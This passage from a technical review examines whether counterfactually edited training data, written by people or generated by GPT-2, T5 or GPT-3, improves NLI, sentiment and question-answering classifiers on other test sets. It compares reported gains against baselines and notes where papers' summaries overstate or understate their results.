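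Another possible explanation is Fan and colleagues' idea that edits cover more of the robust features in reviews than in NLI examples. They didn't test it directly, but the noise experiments offer some indirect evidence. Replacing all the unedited words in reviews improved the SVM on new domains, so those words can't have contributed much that was useful there. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues ran a similar NLI experiment using words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. Replacing all the other words lowered BERT's accuracy on the two MultiNLI development sets by about 5 points, and even 10% noise lowered it slightly. The other words may have contained robust features that people hadn't highlighted, or shortcuts that SNLI and MultiNLI share. The experiment also used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, which left no neutral examples, so the pairs were not typical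 of NLI.

Longer reviews could improve coverage, because an editor has to make many changes to reverse one. Sen and colleagues found that 98% of the sentiment edits changed an emotional word, 75% involved a negation and 39% a hedge such as "maybe". In the shorter hate-speech examples, the most common kind of change appeared in only 55% of edits. But transfer doesn't require long texts, since the sexism edits also came from short ones and gave BERT its largest gain in that study. None of these experiments varied the length of the text or the number of changes while holding everything else fixed.

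Counterfactual edits don't cover everything a sentiment classifier needs either. Fan and colleagues compared errors and found that RoBERTa trained on CAD had more trouble with complex sentences than RoBERTa trained on original data. For example, only the model trained on original data correctly labelled a sentence that calls a film predictable "but" then praises its style and depth. When editors mostly swap words, the classifier gets little practice with sentence structure.

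The sentiment and NLI experiments also differ in their data and models. The NLI CAD has fewer seed examples relative to its size, and models trained on unedited SNLI data can learn shortcuts that still work on MultiNLI. The size-matched sentiment results above come from BERT and simpler classifiers, while Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of counterfactual data depends on the model. On ordinary IMDb reviews, adding human edits to the 1,707 originals raised BERT's accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered the accuracy of XLNet-Large, a stronger pretrained model, by 1.4 points. RoBERTa-Large gained only 0.2 points, even though the edits doubled its training data. They tested only the SVM and BERT on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, so the results for the two larger models are limited to film reviews.

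## Language-model-generated edits scored on many test sets

Most of the results so far come from different classifiers trained on different data, so a larger gain on one test than on another may be due more to differences between the experiments than between the tests. Several studies of machine-written edits reduce this problem by scoring the same classifier on many tests. Gains are largest on new edits from the generator that produced the training data, and less than half as large on edits written by people. On the other tests, gains only roughly track similarity to the training edits.

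### Five ways of producing edits

To build Polyjuice, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on several datasets of paired sentences. The user chooses a kind of change, such as negation or deletion, and can mark where it should go. Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label, so someone has to label each edit afterwards. The output also needs checking, because *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some edits still contained placeholder words.

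*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) introduced RGF, which Sachdeva and colleagues later used for comparison. A retrieval system looks up a question and returns Wikipedia passages with other answers. A T5 model then writes a question to fit each new answer. For example, "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club" becomes "Who captained Richmond's women's team?". The researchers kept a question if at least five of six reading models gave the intended answer, then chose the one that differed from the original in the fewest words. They added 90,000 of the resulting examples to 90,000 from Natural Questions. The passage usually changes too, so only the question is a small edit.

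In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a large RoBERTa classifier on unedited examples and used its gradients to find the words that most affected its answers. They blanked out those words and had T5 fill the gaps to suit a new label. In one example, the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" became "A group of men sitting in a crowded cafe", which contradicts the hypothesis that the men are riding together. They kept an edit only if the RoBERTa classifier gave it the new label. They added up to one edit per example to 20,000 SNLI pairs and, separately, to 8,544 SST-2 sentences, then trained the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on each augmented set.

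*DISCO* (2022) uses GPT-3 to rewrite phrases in NLI examples and an NLI classifier to filter the results. It adds the filtered edits to part of SNLI and to WANLI, an NLI dataset that people built with help from GPT-3.

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, looked for a way to label Polyjuice edits with less human work. They trained a second classifier on 100 human-labelled edits to predict an edit's label from the edit, its seed, the seed's label and the main classifier's predictions for both. This second classifier then labelled 900 more edits, chosen because the model was uncertain about them. They trained the main classifier, a RoBERTa model, on 4,000 SST-2 sentences and then on these 1,000 edits. A parallel experiment on detecting duplicate questions used 20,000 question pairs from the site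 Quora. Some of the edits keep the original label, so this is only partly CAD.

### The gains, test by test

The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same classifier trained without the edits. Tests that most resemble the training edits come first. The figures for Wen and colleagues are averages over their four classifiers. A "(c)" marks pairwise consistency, which is how often a model that gets an original question right also gets the edited version right.

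| Test | Wen and colleagues, NLI | *DISCO*, NLI | Wen and colleagues, sentiment | Balashankar and colleagues, sentiment | Paranjape and colleagues, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New edits by the same generator | – | – | – | +17.3 | +11.5 and +13.2 (c) |
| Same generator, edit type left out of training | – | – | – | +9.7 | +6.6 and +8.6 (c) |
| Human edits | +6.5 | Over 30%, added to WANLI | +4.9 | +3.6 | AmbigQA 0.0, +4.2 (c) |
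| Expert contrast sets | – | – | +5.4 | +2.3 | Quoref +4.1 (c) |
| Challenge sets | Breaking NLI +7.8, stress tests +3.3, GLUE diagnostics +2.8 | Stress tests and similar +6 | – | CheckList: no accuracy reported | AdversarialQA +1.9, +1.2 (c) |
| Text from other sources | MultiNLI +3.6 | +2 | IMDb +2.4, Yelp +1.5 | IMDb +2.0, Yelp +5.3, Amazon +7.1, Twitter +3.3 | SQuAD −0.4, TriviaQA +1.7, HotpotQA +2.8, BioASQ +7.0 |
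| Unedited text from the training source | +1.1 | – | −0.3 | About 0 | −0.7 |
| Size-matched baseline for these figures? | No | No | No | No | No (one separate test on BioASQ) |

(AmbigQA contains clarified versions of questions from Natural Questions. Breaking NLI pairs an SNLI premise with a copy in which one word differs. People wrote AdversarialQA to fool a model, much as others wrote ANLI.)

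The top two rows show how much a classifier can gain by learning one generator's edits. Balashankar and colleagues' classifier gets 19.2% of the Polyjuice edits wrong, averaged over eight edit types, when trained without any edits, and 1.9% wrong when trained with the full method. Training on just the 100 human-labelled edits lowers the error to 5.0%, and 100 examples probably didn't teach the classifier much about sentiment in general.

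They also left out one edit type at a time from all the training data. The error on the missing type then averaged 9.4%, so a little over half of the gain carried over from the other seven types. That carried-over gain ranged from 5 points for quantifiers to 15 for deletions. The training data still contained insertions when deletions were missing, which may have helped on deletions, as it did in Joshi and He's experiment.

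Paranjape and colleagues got a similar result with edits that change the person or thing a question is about and edits that change what the question asks about it. Training on either type improved results on the other about two-thirds as much as training on the matching type did. They conclude that, unlike in Joshi and He's NLI experiment, training on one type does no harm elsewhere. This holds for their own generated questions, but on AmbigQA, Quoref and AdversarialQA, which people wrote, consistency fell below the baseline in four of six cases, by as much as 4.4 points. Training on unrestricted edits raised consistency on all three, although that training set also contained more edits.

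### The same reviews in three versions

Wen and colleagues' sentiment results allow an unusually clean comparison between edited and natural text. Their accuracies on IMDb, its crowd-edited version and its contrast set are all multiples of 1/488, so the three test sets are almost certainly Kaushik and colleagues' 488 original test reviews and the two edited versions of them.

On average, training on the T5 edits added 2.4 points on the originals, 4.9 on the crowd's edits and 5.4 on the experts' edits. All four classifiers gained more on both edited versions than on the originals. Since the films, the reviewers and most of the wording are the same, the extra gain must be related to the editing. But it doesn't seem to depend on one editor's habits, because T5 generated the training edits and two different groups of people wrote the test edits.

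For NLI, the gain also shrinks from 6.5 points on human edits to 3.6 on MultiNLI and 1.1 on ordinary SNLI. Breaking NLI is the exception among the challenge sets, with a gain of 7.8 points, but its pairs differ by a single word, so they closely resemble edits. Most of that average gain comes from BERT-base, which rose from 69.3% to 89.6%. RoBERTa-base started at 91.2% and gained only 0.6 points. Gains depend partly on how accurate the baseline already is, so small differences between rows of the table mean little.

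### Counterexamples

Balashankar and colleagues' classifier gained more on Amazon and Yelp reviews than on either edited version of IMDb. Augmented training removed 36% of its errors on Amazon and 34% on Yelp, compared with 27% on the IMDb reviews edited by crowd workers and 29% on those edited by experts, so lower starting scores don't fully explain the larger gains.

The way they chose the edits seems to explain this. Without selecting edits for uncertainty, the same labelling method gained 2.8 points on Amazon, 2.6 on Yelp and 3.2 on the crowd-edited reviews, its largest gain. Selection added another 4.3 points on Amazon and 2.7 on Yelp, but only about half a point on the edited reviews. They say that selection makes the edits more diverse, which would fit the theory that varied edits preserve more robust features.

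Some of their figures are odd, though. The unaugmented classifier gets 7.8% of the contrast set wrong and 9.2% of ordinary IMDb reviews, although contrast sets are usually harder. Wen and colleagues' RoBERTa models, also trained on SST-2, got 12% to 18% of the contrast set wrong. Balashankar and colleagues also describe the Yelp task as predicting ratings from one to five, but don't explain how they scored a classifier that has only two output labels.

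In question answering, the order nearly reverses. AmbigQA consists of small edits to questions from the training source, yet accuracy on it didn't change. The largest gain, 7.0 points, was on biomedical questions. A low starting score may explain part of this, since the model trained without edits answered 35.9% of the biomedical questions correctly. When Sachdeva and colleagues used the same method with a model that started at 47.9%, the gain was 2.6 points. Gains in consistency follow the expected order more closely: 11.5 and 13.2 points on the generator's own questions, about 4 on AmbigQA and Quoref, and 1.2 on AdversarialQA.

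The results in *DISCO* include another exception. Adding its edits to WANLI raised accuracy by more than 30% on human-edited SNLI pairs and on edited pairs from a harder part of SNLI, but only marginally on edited WANLI pairs. The paper suggests, based on a measure of distance between datasets, that the edits were too unlike WANLI's training data. But training on WANLI's own data gave lower accuracy than training on the edits, even though that data was much closer to the edited WANLI test (a distance of 270, compared with 579 between the edits and WANLI). So this measure of similarity between whole datasets didn't predict which training set would work better.

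Balashankar and colleagues found no significant improvement on the original CheckList tests, despite the gains on contrast sets and reviews. This isn't really a counterexample to those gains, because on CheckList they measured a "failure gap", the difference between a model's true error rate and the rate estimated from their augmented data. A small gap means that the automatic labels are good for estimating failures, but it doesn't show how often the newly trained classifier fails. CheckList has tests for both of their tasks, so they could have reported the classifier's accuracy directly.

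### Would any extra data have done as well?

All the baselines in the table were trained on less data than the augmented models. Wen and colleagues didn't train on extra unedited examples, but they tried other ways of enlarging the training set. One was to add a copy of each example with 30% of its words replaced by synonyms, which should usually leave the label unchanged. This set is at least as large as the one with T5 edits. It shows what extra text can do without any change of label, though it isn't a proper size-matched baseline because a copy adds less than a new example would. The next table compares the average gains.

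| Test | T5 edits | Synonym copies |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, human edits | +6.5 | −0.4 |
| Breaking NLI | +7.8 | −2.3 |
| NLI stress tests | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| GLUE diagnostics | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| MultiNLI | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| IMDb, crowd edits | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| IMDb, expert edits | +5.4 | +2.7 |
| IMDb, original reviews | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| Yelp | +1.5 | +1.1 |

For NLI, label-changing edits clearly produce gains that copies don't, except on the stress tests, where copies give two-thirds of the gain. Those tests include spelling errors and added phrases, so training on slightly altered wording may be enough to help.

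For sentiment, the copies give roughly half the gain on each version of IMDb, and they too help more on the edited reviews than on the originals. The edited reviews may be more sensitive to any improvement in training, so a larger gain on them is weaker evidence that a classifier has learned from counterfactual edits than it seems.

Paranjape and colleagues ran a stricter control for machine-written data, using the same question generator and filter on random Wikipedia passages and again adding 90,000 examples. The model did worse on every test outside the training source than it did with no added data, losing 3.3 points on BioASQ and 5.9 on SQuAD. About a quarter of the examples were wrong in both the random and the counterfactual sets, so noise doesn't explain the difference between them. Starting from a close variant of the original question evidently matters.

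This is less clear in their other experiment, where the model is given only the question and has to find a passage itself. RGF raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 26.8% to 32.3%, but questions from random passages raised it to 29.9%, so more than half of the gain came from extra questions unrelated to the originals.

Their only comparison with an equal number of ordinary examples used the biomedical questions. They took a model already trained on Natural Questions and trained it further on the following data. F1 again measures shared words.

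| Further training examples | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary | 42.9 | 23.7 |
| 500 ordinary, 500 generated | 41.7 | 23.0 |
| 2,000 ordinary | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 ordinary, 1,000 generated | 44.6 | 26.8 |

The generated questions helped about as much as ordinary ones, with slightly lower F1 and, in the larger set, slightly higher exact match. They are therefore useful when biomedical questions are expensive to write. The results don't show that an edit helps a model more than a new example does, but the test came from the same source as the ordinary questions, where CAD has its smallest advantage.

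Paranjape and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from increasing the number of generated questions per original to two, three or four. For Wen and colleagues, increasing the number of edits per example to ten improved the base version of BERT by 2.7 points on MultiNLI but only 0.9 on human-edited SNLI pairs. This looks more like the ordinary benefit of extra data, since edits that mainly taught the classifier more about editing should have helped more on the edited pairs.

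Well-chosen unedited examples can work better than an equal number of edited ones. Qiu and colleagues compared human-edited CAD with a method that selects unedited examples on which the classifier has low confidence and adds a contrastive loss. With T5 as the sentiment classifier, this method did better on every dataset outside the training domain. It changed both the data and the loss, so the result doesn't isolate the value of editing. Still, none of the generated edits in the table were compared with such a strong baseline.

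### Labels from a stronger model

A classifier trained on generated edits also learns from the models that wrote, labelled or filtered them. If one of these models is better at the task than the classifier, some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge, which the classifier would also pick up from any other examples the model labelled.

Balashankar and colleagues provide the best evidence that labels matter. They labelled 1,000 Polyjuice edits in several ways. Assuming that every edit except a negation keeps its seed's label made the classifier slightly worse on all six review tests. Letting the main classifier label the edits changed almost nothing. The method that compares each edit with its seed improved results on all six, so more text alone can't explain these gains. But the labelling model may have been stronger than the main classifier. The paper's list of pretrained models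 includes a large RoBERTa already trained on MultiNLI, alongside base-sized models for sentiment and duplicate questions. If the labelling classifier started from the large one, it had an advantage that came from neither the edits nor the 100 human labels.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a large RoBERTa model filtered edits for smaller and weaker students. Averaged over the NLI tests outside SNLI, BERT-base gained about 8 points and BERT-large about 5. BERT-base also gained 2.4 points on ordinary SNLI, where there is little reason for weaker shortcuts to help. These gains fit the idea that knowledge passed from teacher to student. But RoBERTa-large gained 3.2 points from edits filtered by the same kind of model, while RoBERTa-base gained only 1.5. A stronger filter therefore can't be the whole explanation, and T5 could have contributed knowledge to both RoBERTa models.

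Another experiment tested how much the exact label matters. It replaced the usual loss with one that only trained the classifier not to give an edit its old label, leaving two of the three labels possible. The average score rose from 60.4% to 64.1% with this loss, and to 68.4% when the classifier learned the specific new label. Roughly half of the gain therefore depended on knowing the new label, while the rest required only knowing that the label had changed, which is closer to what CAD is supposed to teach.

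*DISCO* treats its method as a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, the teacher. The paper concludes that the teacher's filtering was essential because WANLI, which also used GPT-3, gave worse results on edited pairs. But WANLI differs from the filtered edits in other ways too, so the comparison can't separate the teacher's contribution from that of the edits. *DISCO* still reports a substantial gain, a 10% improvement in consistency between counterfactual pairs, which is either an average over the three edited tests or a figure for them as a group.

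### What the filters remove

Filtering removed few wrong labels in Paranjape and colleagues' study, though this is one way it could improve results. It removed about 5% of the generated questions and lowered the share of incorrect examples from 30% to 25%, so a quarter of the examples in the data that produced the gains were still incorrect.

Wen and colleagues relied on their filter much more. With random blanks and no special training, only 24% of T5's edits received the intended label from the classifier. Blanking out influential words and training T5 not to restore the original words under a new label increased this to 69%. This measure is weak because they used the same classifier to choose the words, filter the edits and calculate the success rate. Before augmentation, this kind of model scored only 73.6% on human-edited SNLI pairs, so it would reject many good edits and might accept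 bad ones that fit its shortcuts.

Choosing words carefully also matters less than the success rates suggest. FlipDA, an earlier method, blanks out random words, generates ten edits per example and keeps those most likely to have the new label. It raised BERT's average from 60.4% to 66.4%, about three-quarters of the gain from the more elaborate method. The two methods also differ in their prompts and number of attempts, so the remaining 2 points can't be attributed to word choice alone.

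### Which tests appear in the papers

In all these studies, researchers evaluate their own method on tests they chose themselves. Wen and colleagues used a broad selection but left out HANS and ANLI, where earlier results for CAD were very poor or missing. Balashankar and colleagues tested sentiment classification on six outside datasets, but they tested duplicate-question detection only on Polyjuice edits and in the CheckList analysis. The duplicate-question result therefore provides little evidence about transfer.

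The papers' summaries also don't always match their results. Wen and colleagues describe consistent improvements outside the training domain, but the base version of RoBERTa lost 1.9 points on the stress tests. Paranjape and colleagues report that consistency on the three human-written tests rose by 5 to 7 points, but their table shows increases of 1.2 to 4.2. Balashankar and colleagues understate their gains, claiming a 14% to 21% reduction in errors on outside datasets when the figures in their table work out to 22% to 36%. The individual scores are therefore a better guide than the claims made about them, though these discrepancies don't show that anyone hid bad results.

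### Have newer generators changed the pattern?

The generators in the table, GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3, are all several generations old. Newer models write more fluent edits, but fluency wasn't the older models' main problem. Paranjape and colleagues judged 96% of their sampled questions fluent, although a quarter of the filtered examples were incorrect.

The more recent experiments described earlier show a similar pattern, although their generators are much newer than GPT-2. Edits by GPT-4o-mini helped question answering more on altered passages than on other datasets. Edits by OLMo2-7B helped with human-edited film reviews but usually not with human-edited NLI pairs, so the difference between sentiment and NLI remains.

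In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava used a stronger generator, GPT-4o, and a wider set of NLI tests (MultiNLI, SNLI, HANS and all three rounds of ANLI), but they used the generated edits only to detect shortcuts, not to train classifiers. For sentiment, their method found no shortcut that the classifier relied on, and rebalancing the training data by the candidate shortcuts it rejected didn't help. Training a classifier on GPT-4o's label-changing edits and comparing it with a size-matched baseline on those NLI tests would show whether a better generator can help where the human edits of SNLI did not.
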